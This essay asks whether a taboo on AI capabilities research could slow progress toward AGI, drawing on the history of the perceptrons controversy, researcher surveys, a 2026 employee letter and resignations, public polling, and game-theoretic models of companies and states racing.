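A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, used US Navy money to build an early one, the perceptron. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt's rivals, including Marvin Minsky of MIT, preferred symbolic AI, in which a computer follows explicit rules for handling symbols.

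*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines without seeming to get anywhere. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert therefore set out to determine what such machines could and couldn't do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969.

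Suppose a unit with two inputs should switch on when exactly one of them is active. The unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Each input must be strong enough to pass the threshold alone, so the two together will also pass it, and the unit will wrongly switch on. A middle unit that detects when both inputs are active and cancels them out solves the problem.

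Minsky and Papert proved broader limits for perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even only if at least one of its units looks at every point. That defeats the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small, local observations. They proved nothing about networks with more layers, and offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a review that the potential of such networks was still mostly unexplored, but most people took the book as proof that neural networks in general weren't worth pursuing.

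### Where the researchers went

Many researchers had left neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, and by the mid-1960s had moved on to filters for antennas and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic AI and robots at about the same time. These researchers were stuck on a real technical problem, so the field's bad reputation can't explain the whole decline. But Minsky had been arguing against neural networks at conferences since the late 1950s, so the two causes are hard to separate.

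Funding also favoured symbolic AI. The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), could give millions and supported symbolic AI. ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. One of the Navy's programme managers told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Charles Rosen, of the Stanford Research Institute group, needed 18 months to two years to persuade ARPA to fund a robot project, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them. Rosenblatt continued his work, increasingly isolated, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

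Minsky and Papert thought that as many as a hundred groups had once experimented with perceptrons. Olazaran names twelve researchers who worked on neural networks or related topics in the 1970s, seven of them in Europe or Japan, though he says his list is incomplete. Much of the work in this period was closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI, and it met less hostility in those fields. The stigma was strongest in American AI laboratories, so people could avoid it by working in another country or discipline. A taboo on capabilities research would have the same weakness if it took hold only among AI researchers, or only in some countries.

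### The Lighthill report

In Britain, doubts about AI as a whole became official in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill reported on the field for the Science Research Council, which funded university research. He divided AI into automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robotics. He thought automation would succeed only in close contact with engineering, and the models only in close contact with psychology and neurobiology. He wanted robotics absorbed into the other two. James Fleck, who studied the history of AI at Edinburgh University, read this as denying that AI was a field of its own.

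Funding cuts followed the Lighthill report, mainly in robotics, and American agencies later cut robotics too. Neural networks received as much of Lighthill's attention as symbolic AI but were not his main target.

Large-scale British funding returned about ten years later. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project that featured AI prominently, and the British and American governments quickly started their own programmes. Lighthill's criticisms mattered less once officials feared that another country would get ahead.

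### How neural networks came back

Researchers in the 1960s had lacked a way to train the middle layers of a neural network. When a network gives a wrong answer, the error is easy to see at the output, but it is hard to tell which earlier connections caused it. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It needs units whose output rises smoothly, but the units in older networks jumped from off to on.

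Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a method for training multilayer neural networks in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called it unpromising. His thesis committee wasn't enthusiastic either, so he used the method in his 1974 thesis to forecast political trends instead. Minsky remembered Werbos's idea and said he had considered it impractical, partly because computers were so slow and expensive.

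The revival of neural network research began with people who had never stopped working on it. In 1979 two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, organised a small meeting in California for researchers who were working on similar problems but didn't know each other well. A group that formed in San Diego in 1981 included psychologists who had grown dissatisfied with symbolic AI. A private foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the group, though an official at the Office later recalled that nobody had been sure the work would lead to anything. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version of backpropagation. The same year, two other researchers used it to train NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English.

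Neural network research then gained money and people very quickly. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and a conference two years later had 1,500. DARPA approved a $33 million programme. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) drew on a survey of more than 700 scientists in the field, three quarters of whom, according to Olazaran, had joined since 1984. Minsky and Papert published new criticisms in 1988, but this time hardly anyone left.

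Both sides have since told this history in ways that suit them. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to see *Perceptrons* as a decisive refutation because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, and that they rewrote the story once neural networks returned to favour. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version made him a character in something like a fairy tale.

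### Disrepute or slow computers?

Twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper. Disrepute may explain much of that gap, but unsuitable hardware is a rival explanation. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks need enormous numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and repeatedly fetched data from memory, which made training networks with many layers impractical. Companies and governments built some specialised machines in the 1980s, but most of them suited symbolic AI, and there was no consumer market to pay for better ones.

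The solution was graphics chips, which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. Researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same job with two such cores and four graphics chips. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that early computers saved money by reusing one small piece of circuitry. A network built directly in silicon would have needed far more circuitry and would probably have been unaffordable.

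Slow hardware explains the wait for useful products better than it explains the twelve years. Papert pointed out that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers, and said researchers could easily have done them in 1970. The arithmetic supports him. Rumelhart's group trained a network to tell whether the number of active inputs, out of four, was odd or even. That took 45,200 training steps, or very roughly ten million arithmetic operations, which the fastest computers of 1970 could do in seconds. NETtalk took about 12 hours on a 1980s computer. The fastest machines of 1970 could probably have run it too, but few researchers could have got that much time on one.

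Reputation also affected who got computer time. Olazaran finds that the symbolic AI laboratories ARPA funded had privileged access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The funding decisions that left Rosenblatt isolated therefore also caused some of what looks like a shortage of hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

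Disrepute probably delayed research on neural networks by several years, perhaps as much as a decade. It seems to have delayed powerful AI by much less. Many people worked on neural networks after the revival, but the method still took another quarter of a century to clearly beat its rivals on major tasks. It went out of fashion again in the late 1990s, and in 2004 a modest Canadian research programme led by Hinton helped to keep it going. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, which they had trained on two graphics chips made for gamers. If researchers had rediscovered backpropagation in 1975, they would still have had to wait for chips like those.

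After AlexNet, the approaches that had competed with neural networks began to fall into disrepute instead. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that researchers who persisted with their old topics in the years that followed could lose influence. Young scientists had little reason to stick with a consensus that now hurt their careers.

### When "AGI" was an embarrassing word

After the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, many researchers stopped talking about machines with general intelligence. They called their work machine learning or data mining and worked on narrow problems they could solve. A few people wanted to revive the old ambition. Shane Legg, a computer scientist, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book.

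Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and has recalled people at conferences rolling their eyes at its goal. The founders turned to private investors, starting with Peter Thiel, who was already funding people who thought about superintelligence. In 2013 DeepMind showed a system that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and the following year Google bought the company for a reported several hundred million dollars.

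When OpenAI began in December 2015, a small group of backers, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, promised it $1 billion. Sam Altman has said that people thought the founders were insane to talk about AGI, and that a prominent AI scientist privately told reporters not to take them seriously. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after OpenAI had shown that its language models could write plausible paragraphs.

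People who later succeeded may exaggerate how badly others treated them. Still, both companies followed a similar path to the San Diego group. A few committed people got modest support from someone who didn't share the prevailing opinion, produced a striking result, and then attracted far more money. If extra effort adds little to a field's progress, a small remnant can keep up much of its pace. But the later money mattered more, because it brought in thousands of people who had never been believers.

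The embarrassment about AGI probably caused little delay, perhaps a year or two. It applied only to stating AGI as a goal, so researchers who would never have used the word could still improve the methods. AlexNet's creators were trying to recognise images, and the Google researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on translation. If more people had openly pursued AGI in 2005, they might have made some discoveries sooner, but they would have lacked the chips to do much with them. A moral taboo that condemned only the declared pursuit of AGI would not stop the same work.

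Moral disapproval might have had more effect on the founders than ridicule did. An investor like Thiel can treat ridicule as a sign that others have overlooked an opportunity, and it makes talented believers cheaper to hire. He might have been warier of an investment that disgusted his friends. But several of the founders already believed that AGI could be catastrophic, and went ahead because they thought somebody would build it anyway and that it had better be someone who took the danger seriously. Legg said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of this century, and Musk backed OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might build.

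## How would a change in researchers' attitudes slow the work, and has it begun?

Alarm about AI slows the work only if it changes what people do, and several founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were alarmed but did the work anyway. Researchers might quit, or fewer students might enter the field. Staff might refuse certain projects or want more pay to work on them. Scientists might share fewer results, and investors or universities might withdraw their support.

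### When people leave

Resignations get the most attention, but companies can hire replacements. In the earlier illustration, AGI is six years away and four of those years are divisible work. If people responsible for a fifth of the world's research effort left and nobody replaced them, AGI would arrive nearly four months late. If each replacement were half as productive as the person who left, the delay would be just under two months, and if they were 90% as productive, about ten days.

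Top AI researchers seem hard to replace, even though companies have many candidates and AI agents can take over some routine work. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million each, which it probably wouldn't have done if the next candidates were nearly as good. A researcher who leaves also takes unwritten knowledge with her, such as which promising methods failed in large training runs. The field as a whole loses little, though, if she takes that knowledge to a rival.

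AI researchers don't seem to think their own effort matters most to progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked participants how halving various inputs over the previous decade would have affected AI progress. Participants thought that halving researchers' effort would have slowed it less than halving the fall in the cost of computing. Their estimates varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

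### Recruits, refusals and pay

If students came to find capabilities research shameful, fewer would enter the field, and companies would eventually have fewer good candidates to replace researchers who resign. This would take years, because a student who chooses a different doctorate today would probably not have become an experienced researcher until the 2030s. The effect would come too late to matter if AGI arrives before 2030, but it could matter a great deal if AGI arrives around 2050.

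Staff can also stay in their jobs and refuse particular work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Capabilities research is harder to refuse because it is so much of what a leading AI company does. Staff might more easily refuse to automate AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One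 forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Staff who wanted to refuse would face the same problem, because a model that is better at programming is both a product for customers and a step towards automated research.

If the work became shameful, employers would probably have to pay people more to do it. The economist Scott Stern found the reverse effect among biologists, who accepted lower salaries from employers that let them pursue and publish science. If an AI company had to pay 25% more per person, a fixed salary budget would cover a fifth fewer people, but a company that spends billions on chips could probably increase the budget. The extra pay would also attract people who mind the work less. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found in a laboratory experiment that work people considered immoral paid more,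 and that those least troubled by acting immorally were more likely to do it.

### Less sharing and less money

If researchers were embarrassed to present their results, groups behind the leaders would have fewer ideas to copy. But companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. The reason interviewees usually gave for secrecy was competitive advantage. A few doubted that secrets would last, partly because employees change jobs. Shame would therefore reduce sharing mainly among academics, such as the three who found a cheaper way to train a language model.

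Investors became more nervous during the autumn. In mid-September, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) attributed the past year's rise in share prices mainly to optimism about AI. By early November, Digital Journal was reporting heavy losses for technology firms as the American midterm elections raised fears about AI. Investors who sell to avoid losses may not think the research is wrong, but a long slump would still leave companies with less to spend on it.

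There is already some stigma in universities against talking about AGI. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of runaway self-improvement risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said people in universities worried about losing funding if they discussed such things. Academics who want to warn about AGI face the same risk as those who want to build it, so this stigma may even delay a taboo.

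### What researchers say about the pace

Three surveys have asked AI researchers how fast the field should move. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues, though most questions went to only some of them. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About as many chose slower progress as faster, but only 4.8% wanted it to be much slower, while 15.6% wanted it much faster.

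In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Four in ten respondents thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% thought it should (Tech Brew, 2025). The Cybernews survey of October 2026 is the most recent and the most favourable to slowing down, but it had only 103 respondents. More than half want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

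| Survey | What it asked about | Slower or stopped | Current pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The pace that would make people most optimistic | 34.7% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | About 40% disagreed | No such option | 29% agreed |
| Cybernews, 2026, as reported by Alliancy | The pace of the most powerful models | Nearly 40% slower, 15.7% a temporary halt | About 25% | At most about a fifth |

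The table doesn't establish a rise from 35% to 55% in three years, because the questions differed and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The pace has also roughly doubled, at least at Anthropic, so someone who was content with it in 2023 could ask for a slowdown today without having changed their mind.

The surveys also differ widely on how worried researchers are. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. They criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their own question has a different weakness,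 because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now.

Another of the London results may be more discouraging for supporters of a taboo. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI, including deliberate misuse and overuse. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use it. A researcher who thinks this way can be appalled by deepfakes but see nothing wrong with a better training method. But two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Many therefore don't consider the research morally neutral.

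These studies include few of the people whose attitudes matter most. The London questionnaire was in English, 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China. Surveys of authors also miss company engineers who never publish. Field and colleagues interviewed only seven people who worked at a leading company at the time, and 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. About 15% of those invited answered the 2023 survey, and under 8% answered the London one.

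The published results don't show how many AI researchers think capabilities research is wrong, or how many would turn down a job doing it. Asking researchers these two questions would measure progress towards a taboo much better than asking them about the ideal speed of AI development.

### The letter and the resignations

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A later copy of the letter has 1,386 signatures, including those of several chief scientists and company founders.

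The letter asks for a way to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Gold (2026) overstates this in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which describes staff urging the government to slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's limited request helped attract signatures, as did avoiding the word "pause" and not spelling out the danger of extinction. The signatories still disagree about deliberate pacing. Google's Danny Sawyer thinks it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

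The signatures equal about 28% of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues counted at the top companies. That is more than the quarter of players who could change the convention in Centola's naming experiment. But some signatories aren't technical staff, the companies have probably grown, and signing a letter is a much smaller step than changing jobs. The signatories are also helping to spread a different convention from the view that capabilities research is shameful.

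Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his company shares. He had worked on pretraining, which produces the base model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved to Anthropic only this year because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously.

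Some colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes employees who had urged their executives to pause development.

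NDTV also lists five earlier departures: Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026, and Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders from OpenAI. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a leader of its safety work, but the other four worked on safety or governance. Losing safety researchers does not slow a company's progress toward AGI. Some of the five also kept working on AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic and signed the July letter from there, and Sutskever founded a company whose stated goal is to build safe superintelligence.

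Coxon is therefore unusual because he left capabilities research and did not move to a rival. If one of 5,000 equally productive specialists leaves and nobody takes the job, research effort falls by 0.02%. The effect could be much larger if his example deters future recruits, but there is little public evidence on whether hiring has become harder or more expensive since September.

### Wanting a slowdown while doing the work

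Researchers can sign the letter and keep doing capabilities research without thinking the work is disgraceful. The signatories argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, calls the race deadly and adds that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Similarly, a factory owner can sincerely want a law against pollution but refuse to pay for filters until his competitors have to.

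In their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. So someone who chose "slower" was supporting a slowdown for everybody, and might still think it right to keep working while rivals did.

Hubinger is an especially clear example of the difference. He believes his field may well kill everyone, says so under his own name, and works for one of the companies in the race. He works on safety, so it isn't hypocritical of him to stay, but he evidently doesn't regard helping such a company as unthinkable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the same attitude among executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

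Coxon rejected the excuse that somebody else would do it. In his resignation thread, as translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He didn't think a private company should be taking that gamble. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him urging his former colleagues to "call for different conditions", though he did not tell them to resign. He also suggested that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

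The demand for coordination could still lead to a narrower norm. If the companies agreed on a maximum pace, researchers who had asked for the agreement might be ashamed to help their employer break it. They could accept that norm without deciding that their whole careers had been wrong.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

Attitudes can look stable because people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who disliked their governments had kept quiet because they thought they were alone, or would be alone in speaking out. Once a few spoke out safely, others joined them, which made speaking out even safer.

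The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how sensitive this process is to small differences between people. Adapted to AI, his example has 100 researchers who would all like to object. The first will speak even if nobody else does. The second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. When the first objects, the other 99 eventually follow. But if the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody joins in. The two groups would be hard to tell apart in a survey, because their opinions are almost identical.

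An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can modestly change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many of their peers agreed. When the experimenters told some of the men the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

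There is some evidence that staff at AI companies are more worried about AI than they say in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but express fear in private. Egypt Independent, relaying a *New York Times* report, describes encrypted chats and private dinners where staff discussed how to raise awareness of the risks. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

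That message also suggests that worried people inside Anthropic already knew they weren't alone. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that conversations about self-improving AI were common and that their leaders encouraged these conversations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that it helps "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He meant that people would know that others were concerned, and that those others knew it too. Because these concerns are already so openly discussed, another revelation of researchers' fears might not change much at these companies. It could have more effect in universities, where people who raise the subject still fear ridicule.

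Researchers may also be hiding the opinion that their own work is morally wrong, but nobody knows how many hold it. Open dissent spread within days in September, but most dissenters spoke about how dangerous AI was, and few left the industry as Coxon had.

### What the public wants

The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

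The wording of the first question probably increased support for a pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could either agree that AI is good enough now and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or prefer to continue for significant benefits. The first option implies that people would lose little from a pause. Respondents might well answer differently if the question offered a cure for a relative's illness.

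A poll's wording can also raise support for restrictions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll in which 64% of American adults thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never create it. People find it easier to oppose a hypothetical machine that nobody has proved safe than better versions of something they use.

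Mentioning foreign rivals also makes a difference for some people. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted to continue. On a separate question, nearly half of them thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks. Digi24 reports that majorities in several other countries would accept falling behind if it meant a safer and more responsible approach. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, adds that in Europe and Canada, supporters of different parties mostly shared concern about the pace of AI development.

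Public First interviewed people within a week of Coxon's resignation, when newspapers were full of warnings from AI researchers, so some of this alarm may fade. It is also unclear how seriously people meant their answers. On average, 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but far fewer adults live as if they believed it.

People can want a pause without finding the research disgraceful, just as most voters want lower speed limits outside their children's school without despising people who design cars. To measure a taboo, a pollster could ask whether respondents would be ashamed if their daughter took a job at an AI company, or would refuse to rent a flat to someone who worked there. Those answers would better reflect the pressures Geoffrey Miller expects researchers to face.

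### Whether to shame researchers

People who want to slow AI disagree about how to treat those who build it. Katja Grace and Miller expected stigma to slow the work, but Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, thinks hostility towards researchers backfires. Researchers who feel attacked have reason to dismiss their critics' arguments and to avoid critics who might otherwise have persuaded them.

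The London survey supports Byrnes to some extent. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, about 1% were most worried about existential risk or control of AI, and 10% about hype. Someone who thinks talk of superintelligence is hype won't feel guilty when a stranger accuses her of endangering humanity, and is more likely to think the stranger has believed the hype. Shaming is more likely to work on researchers who already accept that the danger is real, but many of them would reply that if they stopped, a less careful company would take their place.

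Coxon's resignation is a small example of the gentler approach. He strongly condemned the companies' conduct, but he had done the same work himself and described his former colleagues as people caught in a race. Within a day, a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. A protester who called the same people murderers would probably not have won that agreement.

But Hubinger could agree easily because agreeing did not require him to leave. Supporters of shaming can argue that researchers have heard polite warnings for a decade while the field kept growing. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no one has tested how AI researchers respond to different kinds of criticism. Campaigners might avoid part of the dispute by condemning particular decisions, such as a company's refusal to join a pacing agreement. Many signers of the July letter could then take their side.

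## Could a taboo bind rival companies and states?

A company that joined a pacing agreement would still worry that its rivals were secretly going faster, and governments would have the same worry about each other. Gan describes the problem as a game between two countries, each of which can stop or race to build more capable AI. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one races, in which case that country gets it all. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and stopping subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value to both is 10% if both stop, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

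The first column of numbers shows what a country can expect in each case. The other two give the results of Gan's formula for a more dangerous technology.

| What the countries do | 20% risk if one races, 40% if both | 40% risk if anyone races | 80% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This country races alone | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
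| This country stops alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the first column, both countries would rather stop together (2.5) than race together (1.0). But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country stops, a country gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by stopping. If the other races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by stopping. So both race, and both do worse than if they had stopped.

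In the second column, racing alone is so dangerous that it leaves a country worse off than if both stopped. Each country will therefore stop if it trusts its rival to stop, but will still race if it expects its rival to race. At 80%, stopping is better whatever the other country does. This only requires each government to believe that an AI system it built itself could destroy it, even if neither cares about the other.

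Disgrace could also change the outcome, even if leaders don't believe in the danger. In the first column, a penalty of more than 0.7 for racing would make stopping the better choice in every case. But a country that races in secret suffers disgrace only if somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure were one in three, the penalty would have to exceed 2.1, which is over half of what sole control is worth. Gan chose these values for illustration, and nobody knows what values a real government would assign.

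### How bad does losing control have to look?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how much leaders would have to fear losing control of superintelligence for a moratorium to be in their own interest. It assumes a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses to work on safety has none. Suppose two equally capable countries are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything. Under the paper's formulas, both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each stops whatever the other does. Between those values, each stops only if it trusts the other to stop.

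Someone who thinks losing control means human extinction might put the harm far above 8.9. The leaders of the United States and China evidently don't, or they think the chance of losing control is much lower than 15%. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI would make restraint easier.

The country that is behind is harder to persuade. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both countries took the same care. If losing control is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader stops and the follower races. The leader can be careful and still probably win, but the follower has its best chance if it hurries. A taboo that took hold only in the leading country could therefore leave its rival racing alone.

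The paper argues that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cites the 2023 Bletchley summit and the network of national AI safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence that they are close to stopping capabilities research, since a government can fund a safety institute and an AI race at the same time.

### Rival companies

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

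Let α be how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β how fast they shrink as its rival's capability grows. The result depends on the risk of disaster per unit of time, averaged in a particular way over a race that starts level with safety research:

- **Risk below (1 − g)(α − β):** the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because racing pays each of them more.
- **Risk between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
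- **Risk above (1 − g)α:** racing forever is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The first boundary is lower because a company that slows down together with its rival loses some growth but also faces less competition, whereas a company that slows down alone gets no benefit in return.

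A norm could matter most in the middle range. If both companies already see that they would gain from restraint, they still need confidence in each other, which a shared belief that racing is shameful might provide. Below that range, the norm would have to make racing less attractive, perhaps by driving staff and customers away from companies that race. The model leaves out any concern the companies have for people's lives, and Fudenberg and Koh say such concern would make a safe pace easier to sustain.

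Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company could race for months before its rival noticed, and then keep its lead. In the middle range, a safe pace lasts only if rivals notice racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also move between these companies and talk to each other, which makes a race harder to hide, though a government laboratory can forbid its staff to leave for a rival or talk to researchers elsewhere.

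### A ban that the Soviet Union broke

Bill Joy's model for giving up dangerous knowledge was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons. In 1972, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but it had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that Soviet leaders set up in the early 1970s. By most estimates, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued for years about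 whether to believe them.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same until he visited their old sites in 1991.

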